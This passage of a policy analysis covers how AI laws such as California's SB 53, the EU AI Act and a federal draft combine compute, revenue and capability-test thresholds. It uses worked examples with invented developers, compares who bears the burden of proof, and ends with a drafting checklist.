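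Their comparison doesn't cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after one caught the other cheating. Belfield partly answers the second question by proposing that only countries with certified AI regulation could import advanced chips. Like the backstop in the minimum tax, this needs no court. But it shares the backstop's weakness, because the countries that control the chip supply would be unlikely to cut off the United States.

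### Joint testing by national institutes

Governments could also measure capability together. Belfield proposes building an international agency out of the network of AI safety institutes, whose members include Britain, Japan, Singapore, the United States and the EU's AI Office. In a November 2024 pilot, American, British and Singaporean testers led a joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results. The pilot resembled the 1988 nuclear experiment in that governments measured the same object and learned how much their measurements differed.

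However, the network consists mostly of allies. China was not among the members that Belfield listed in 2024, although it had committed to creating an institute. Rivals would have more trouble working together. A government could submit a weaker model than its best, and nobody could tell from the test. Sharing the hardest questions about biological weapons could also teach a rival something dangerous, or let it train a model to answer them wrongly.

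Testing models that anyone can download would avoid part of this problem, because no government would have to hand over a secret model. Suppose a treaty bans training above 10²⁷ operations because its members expect dangerous hacking ability to appear at about that level. If their institutes find the same ability in a public model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, they have shared evidence that the limit is too high. They would still need the chip records to know whether anyone was secretly training a more capable model.

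## Drafting a trigger that uses both kinds of evidence

A legislature can order a developer to produce evidence and decide what follows if none arrives, which treaty partners usually can't do. This lets it combine a figure that is fairly easy to check, such as revenue or training compute, with a capability result that is more directly related to the danger. How the clause joins the two conditions determines which errors the trigger tends to produce.

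### Both, either, or one after the other

A clause that requires both conditions tends to miss dangerous developers, because a developer that fails either one is exempt, while a clause that accepts either condition tends to cover harmless developers. The third option is to start an inquiry when a developer meets the first condition and use the second to decide the outcome. Whether this option misses dangerous developers or covers harmless ones depends on who loses when the inquiry is inconclusive.

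Suppose a clause with a compute threshold and a capability test applies to 100 dangerous developers and 100 harmless ones. Eighty of the dangerous developers and 20 of the harmless ones are above the threshold. The test is right for 60% of developers, wrong for 10% and inconclusive for 30%, regardless of their compute.

| Rule | Dangerous developers covered | Harmless developers covered |
|---|---|---|
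| Both conditions clearly met | 48 | 2 |
| Either condition clearly met | 92 | 28 |
| Compute opens an inquiry, and the regulator must prove the capability | 48 | 2 |
| Compute opens an inquiry, and the developer must disprove the capability | 72 | 8 |

An inquiry in which the regulator bears the burden of proof gives the same results as requiring both conditions, but the regulator tests only 100 developers instead of 200. If the developer bears the burden instead, the trigger covers an additional 24 dangerous developers and six harmless ones.

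### The developers that SB 53 lets off

SB 53 applies its strictest duties only to developers with both high compute and high revenue. In July 2025 the bill covered every developer above 10²⁶ operations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed adding a $100 million revenue test to avoid burdening small startups, and by September the revenue threshold was $500 million.

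A developer that meets only the compute condition has to report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with each new model that gives details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Under the text in AGORA, it doesn't have to write a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk or tell the state about risks from models it uses internally. A developer with low revenue is therefore exempt from the duties that would reveal what its model can do. The yearly review of the Act's definitions is unlikely to change this, because its stated aim is to keep the stricter category for "well-resourced" developers.

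New York had a narrower gap until its 2026 amendment, because its original test was based on spending on compute and could cover a laboratory that had raised a lot of money but sold little.

The Great American AI Act, the federal draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would widen the gap. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, even its lighter duties would apply only to developers with gross revenue above $50 million, so a laboratory with a leading model but no customers would have none of those duties.

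### How the EU's presumption works

The EU AI Act classifies models by compute and capability, not revenue. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters the "systemic risk" category if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

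The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. A developer that has planned a large enough training run may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run finishes. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition.

When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Commission guidelines require this argument to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission rejects arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated". The model then stays in the systemic-risk category, without the Commission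 having to prove that it is dangerous.

The Commission may also designate a model without a notification, either when a developer failed to report it or when it is below the compute threshold but meets the Act's other criteria.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts helps the Commission find such models. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must set out the facts and reasons, and it may include information the panel gathered itself. The AI Office then has two weeks to open an inquiry or close the alert, according to SpringLex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). The model's status does not change until the Commission makes a decision.

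A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. Article 52 doesn't extend that right to a developer that tried to rebut the compute presumption and failed, although its model may also fall behind the frontier. The article also sets no deadline for the Commission to rule on a rebuttal. A drafter copying the EU design should extend the right to these developers and add a deadline.

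### Who loses when the evidence is unclear

Suppose a law applies to models that can solve more than 50% of a set of hacking tasks. A regulator's contractor tests one model through the public interface for two weeks, and it scores 44%. Everyone agrees that more time and better access might raise the score. If the regulator has to prove that the model can exceed 50%, the regulator loses. If the law instead presumes that it can, the developer has to show that the model stays below 50% even in a serious attempt, and the contractor's result doesn't show that.

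Only the developer can readily show whether its model meets the threshold, because it has the model's weights, the training logs and the results of its own tests. It gains by withholding this evidence unless the model is presumed to meet the threshold. That presumption gives a developer whose model is below the threshold a reason to produce the evidence.

The first condition still has to make the presumed fact likely. American courts generally require a rational connection between the fact the government proves and the fact the law presumes. High training compute has such a connection to capability, and a much stronger one than high revenue alone.

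The connection can also weaken over time. Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites Epoch AI's projections of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If most of those are behind the frontier, the regulator will spend its time on rebuttals that should succeed.

Unlike ByteDance, some companies have won such arguments under the Digital Markets Act. Apple told the European Commission in November 2025 that its advertising and maps services had passed the numerical thresholds, but argued that neither was an important gateway between businesses and their customers. The Commission agreed ten weeks later, according to its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

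The Commission has also used the Act's other route, which doesn't depend on the presumption. LexBlog's *When the Rubber Hits the Digital Road* (2025) notes that Apple's iPad operating system was the first service designated this way. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, both below the thresholds. These precedents suggest that a numerical presumption can leave room for judgement both above and below the thresholds, although deciding whether a maps service is an important gateway doesn't require testing a dangerous capability.

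### When a developer refuses access

A compute presumption doesn't help against a developer that is below the threshold or hides how much compute it used. A fine for refusing an inspection may not help either if it costs less than the duties the inspection would trigger. The clause can remove the advantage of refusing by treating the model as above the capability threshold until the developer cooperates.

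The Digital Markets Act contains a milder version of this rule. The Commission may designate a company below the numerical thresholds "on the basis of the facts available" if the company obstructs an investigation. The failure to comply must be significant and must continue after the Commission has given the company a reasonable time to comply and a chance to comment.

The Commission still needs some facts under that rule. American federal judges can go further and treat disputed facts as established if one side in a lawsuit disobeys an order to hand over evidence.

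Refusing access doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, and a developer may have good reasons. The evaluator's security may be poor, or the request may extend to models that have nothing to do with the inquiry. A fair clause would therefore:

- require a written request and allow time to answer it
- presume only the capability that the refused test was meant to measure
- end the presumption once the developer gives access and the test is complete
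- use the presumption to impose testing and safeguards, and never as proof of a crime

Trade secrecy is a more serious objection, because a leak of the weights could help both competitors and attackers. Lawmakers can protect secrets without excusing a developer's refusal to share them. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* shows that the AI Act requires officials to keep confidential the trade secrets they receive from developers of systemic-risk models. SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish, but they have to justify each redaction and keep the original for five years. The federal draft would give auditors unredacted material and let developers set reasonable security rules.

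A developer could use those security rules to refuse access without saying so. It might allow an evaluator 200 queries over three days and claim to have given access. The clause should therefore specify the minimum access, including the model versions, number of queries, working time and whether safeguards are off. Evaluators could work on the developer's machines so that the weights never leave the building. Someone outside both organisations should be able to settle disputes over access within days.

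### Three developers under each design

Northgate and Pinlab are invented developers. Northgate has $5 billion in revenue and a model, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that outside tests place well behind the frontier. Pinlab has $50 million in revenue and a leading model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Its investors paid the training cost of about $280 million. An outside test has put Pinlab's model above the law's capability threshold.

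Holloway also has a leading model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, but nobody outside the company has tested it. Holloway reports only $20 million in revenue because another company with the same owner sells access to the model and books $3 billion.

A law aimed at dangerous capabilities should cover Pinlab and Holloway but not Northgate. The table labels errors "wrongly covered" or "missed". The revenue threshold is $500 million, and an inquiry opens above 10²⁵ operations.

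| Design | Northgate: high revenue, ordinary model | Pinlab: low revenue, leading model | Holloway: leading model, revenue in an affiliate, untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue alone | Wrongly covered | Missed | Covered only with an affiliate rule |
| Outside test result alone | Not covered | Covered | Missed |
| Revenue and compute above 10²⁶ (SB 53's strictest duties) | Not covered | Missed | Covered, thanks to the affiliate rule |
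| Revenue and test result | Not covered | Missed | Missed |
| Revenue or test result | Wrongly covered | Covered | Covered only with an affiliate rule |
| Inquiry, regulator must prove the capability | Not covered | Covered | Missed if it refuses access |
| Inquiry, with a rule on refused access | Not covered | Covered | Covered if it refuses or the test is positive |
| EU presumption | Covered unless its rebuttal succeeds | Covered | Covered, since it has no tests to support a rebuttal |

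Requiring both revenue and a test result covers nobody, although it may look like the most careful design. SB 53 does better with Holloway because it counts affiliates' revenue and doesn't depend on a test result, but it still misses Pinlab. Under the federal draft, Pinlab would escape even the lighter duties, because its revenue is exactly $50 million and those duties would apply only above that amount.

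The last two designs work best. Northgate has to rebut the EU's presumption, but the presumption covers Holloway without the regulator having to request access first. A rule on refused access can't apply until the regulator has asked for access to run tests.

Both designs depend on the compute threshold. If Pinlab trained its next model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, neither would take effect automatically. In the EU, the scientific panel could still raise an alert and the Commission could designate the model, but a law without the power to designate models would not cover it.

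The law can still use revenue to decide who pays. A $1 million audit would cost Pinlab 2% of its revenue and Northgate 0.02%. The state could pay for Pinlab's audit, or reduce its paperwork, without exempting its model from testing. The *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) recommends broadly similar tiers, though in one of its examples smaller companies would have to report but not run evaluations. That would be a mistake for Pinlab, because the law was written to address models like its own.

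### A drafting checklist

Who decides whether a trigger has been met affects most of the other drafting choices. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) argues that no state agency can match the federal Commerce Department's capacity to write complex technical rules. Illinois requires auditors to follow accepted standards but gives no agency explicit power to set them, and the developer pays the auditor. The federal draft would let a government centre license auditors and set minimum requirements for their work. However, the draft doesn't make clear what happens when an auditor finds a developer's safeguards inadequate (Bullock 2026), so the statute has to specify the consequence.

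An agency should be able to revise the trigger quickly, but only within limits. Arnold and Bernardo suggest regular reviews and a purpose clause, which could confine changes to the most advanced models or to those that materially increase a named risk. The agency could then lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve, but couldn't use the law to regulate ordinary chatbots.

Developers also need a way to have duties lifted when they are no longer needed. Meta asked the Commission in March 2024 to release its Marketplace service from its duties after removing business users. The Commission agreed in April 2025, once the service had fewer than 10,000 business users. Thirteen months would be a long time to keep unnecessary duties on an AI model.

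Appeals can take longer still. In May 2026 Apple and Meta were still awaiting judgment on challenges to their designations that they had filed in 2023. If a clause suspended its duties during an appeal, it might not protect anyone until the model was obsolete. A competitor may also want a ruling reviewed, as Opera did when it challenged the Commission's decision not to designate Microsoft's competing web browser.

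| Item | What the clause should settle | A workable starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | Which quantity opens the inquiry, and what counts towards it | Training compute, including fine-tuning and synthetic data; revenue used only to share costs |
| Accounting standard | How to calculate revenue, over what period and in which currency | A named standard, an express rule for sales through partners, and an auditor's report on the single figure |
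| Affiliates | Whose revenue and compute to add together | Everyone under common control, joint projects, and any successor that receives the models |
| Test method | Tasks, human baseline, tools, attempts, minimum effort and margin of error | Capability described in the statute; test details in regulations, with a replacement if a test becomes obsolete |
| Decider | Who makes the finding, and what access they have | A public agency with express power to define the capability and commission tests; a presumption if the developer refuses |
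| Deadline | When to notify, give access and decide | Two weeks to notify, 30 days to give access, 45 working days to decide after testing |
| Appeal | Who can challenge a finding, and whether duties continue meanwhile | Review by a court, with duties in force unless the judge suspends them |
| Revision | Who can change the threshold or the measure, how often and within what limits | Yearly review by the agency under a purpose clause; release for a developer that brings new evidence after six months |
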